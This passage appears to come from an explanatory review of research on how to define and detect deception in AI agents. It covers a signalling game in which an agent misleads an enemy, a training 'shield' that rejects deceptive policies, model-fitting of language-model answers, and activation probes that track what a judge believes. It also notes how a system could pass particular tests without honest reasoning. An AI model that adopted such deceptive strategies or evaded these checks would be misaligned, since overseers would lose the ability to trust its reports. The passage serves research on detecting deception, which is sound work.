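In their example, an army is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It defends or retreats, and an enemy who sees only that choice decides whether to attack. The army gains 2 if it is not attacked. It also gains 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak. The enemy wants to attack only a weak army. In equilibrium, the army always defends and the enemy attacks only if the army retreats.

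When the army is weak, the enemy holds back just as it would if it had seen that the army was strong, so it falsely believes that the army is strong. If the enemy were certain not to attack, a weak army would retreat, for a payoff of 3 instead of 2, so it defends in order to prevent an attack. The third condition holds only because the army defends whatever its strength, and so by this definition of belief has no belief about its strength. This would not count as lying under the traditional definition, which requires the speaker to believe that the statement is false.

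An advantage of the definition is that a computer can check it. Sahbane and colleagues trained an agent with a "shield" that tested each new policy for deception in every possible situation and rejected any that failed. In both of their small games, the agent learned the best honest policy. An older method, which removes the agent's influence on the target during training, also prevented deception, but it kept the agent from learning anything in a game where it could gain only by informing the target.

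The check requires a complete list of situations and a known payoff for each agent, and neither is available for a chatbot. It also counts anything that guides behaviour in the right way as a belief, including what *Did you lie?* would class as a reflex. The French translation task resembles this behavioural test because it tests whether answers depend on the user's supposed gender, but the researchers treated it as one piece of evidence about belief, not as a definition of it.

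### Matching behaviour and computing it

Researchers can also fit a recursive model to an AI system's answers, as they do with people's. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) uses a model of polite speech, in which a speaker balances being informative, being kind and making a certain impression on a listener who reasons about the speaker. The fitted weights describe which of these goals a language model's answers favour, but they do not show that the language model represents a listener.

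A simple rule can produce much the same behaviour as reasoning about a judge, as with the computer opponent in the marble game. A program that denies 85 per cent of faults, without modelling a judge, matches the level-2 contractor as long as 30 per cent of buildings have faults. If the judge learned that 80 per cent of buildings had faults, the level-2 contractor would lie far less, but the program would still deny 85 per cent of faults.

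Changing what the judge knows, wants or suspects can rule out simple substitutes for recursive reasoning, but a speaker with a more elaborate set of habits could still pass any particular test. If the speaker is an AI system, researchers can also examine its internal activations. A probe might find activations that track what the judge believes, but the system could hold this information without using it to choose what to report. The evidence would be stronger if researchers altered those activations to represent a more suspicious judge and the system's lies changed by the amount the recursive model predicts.
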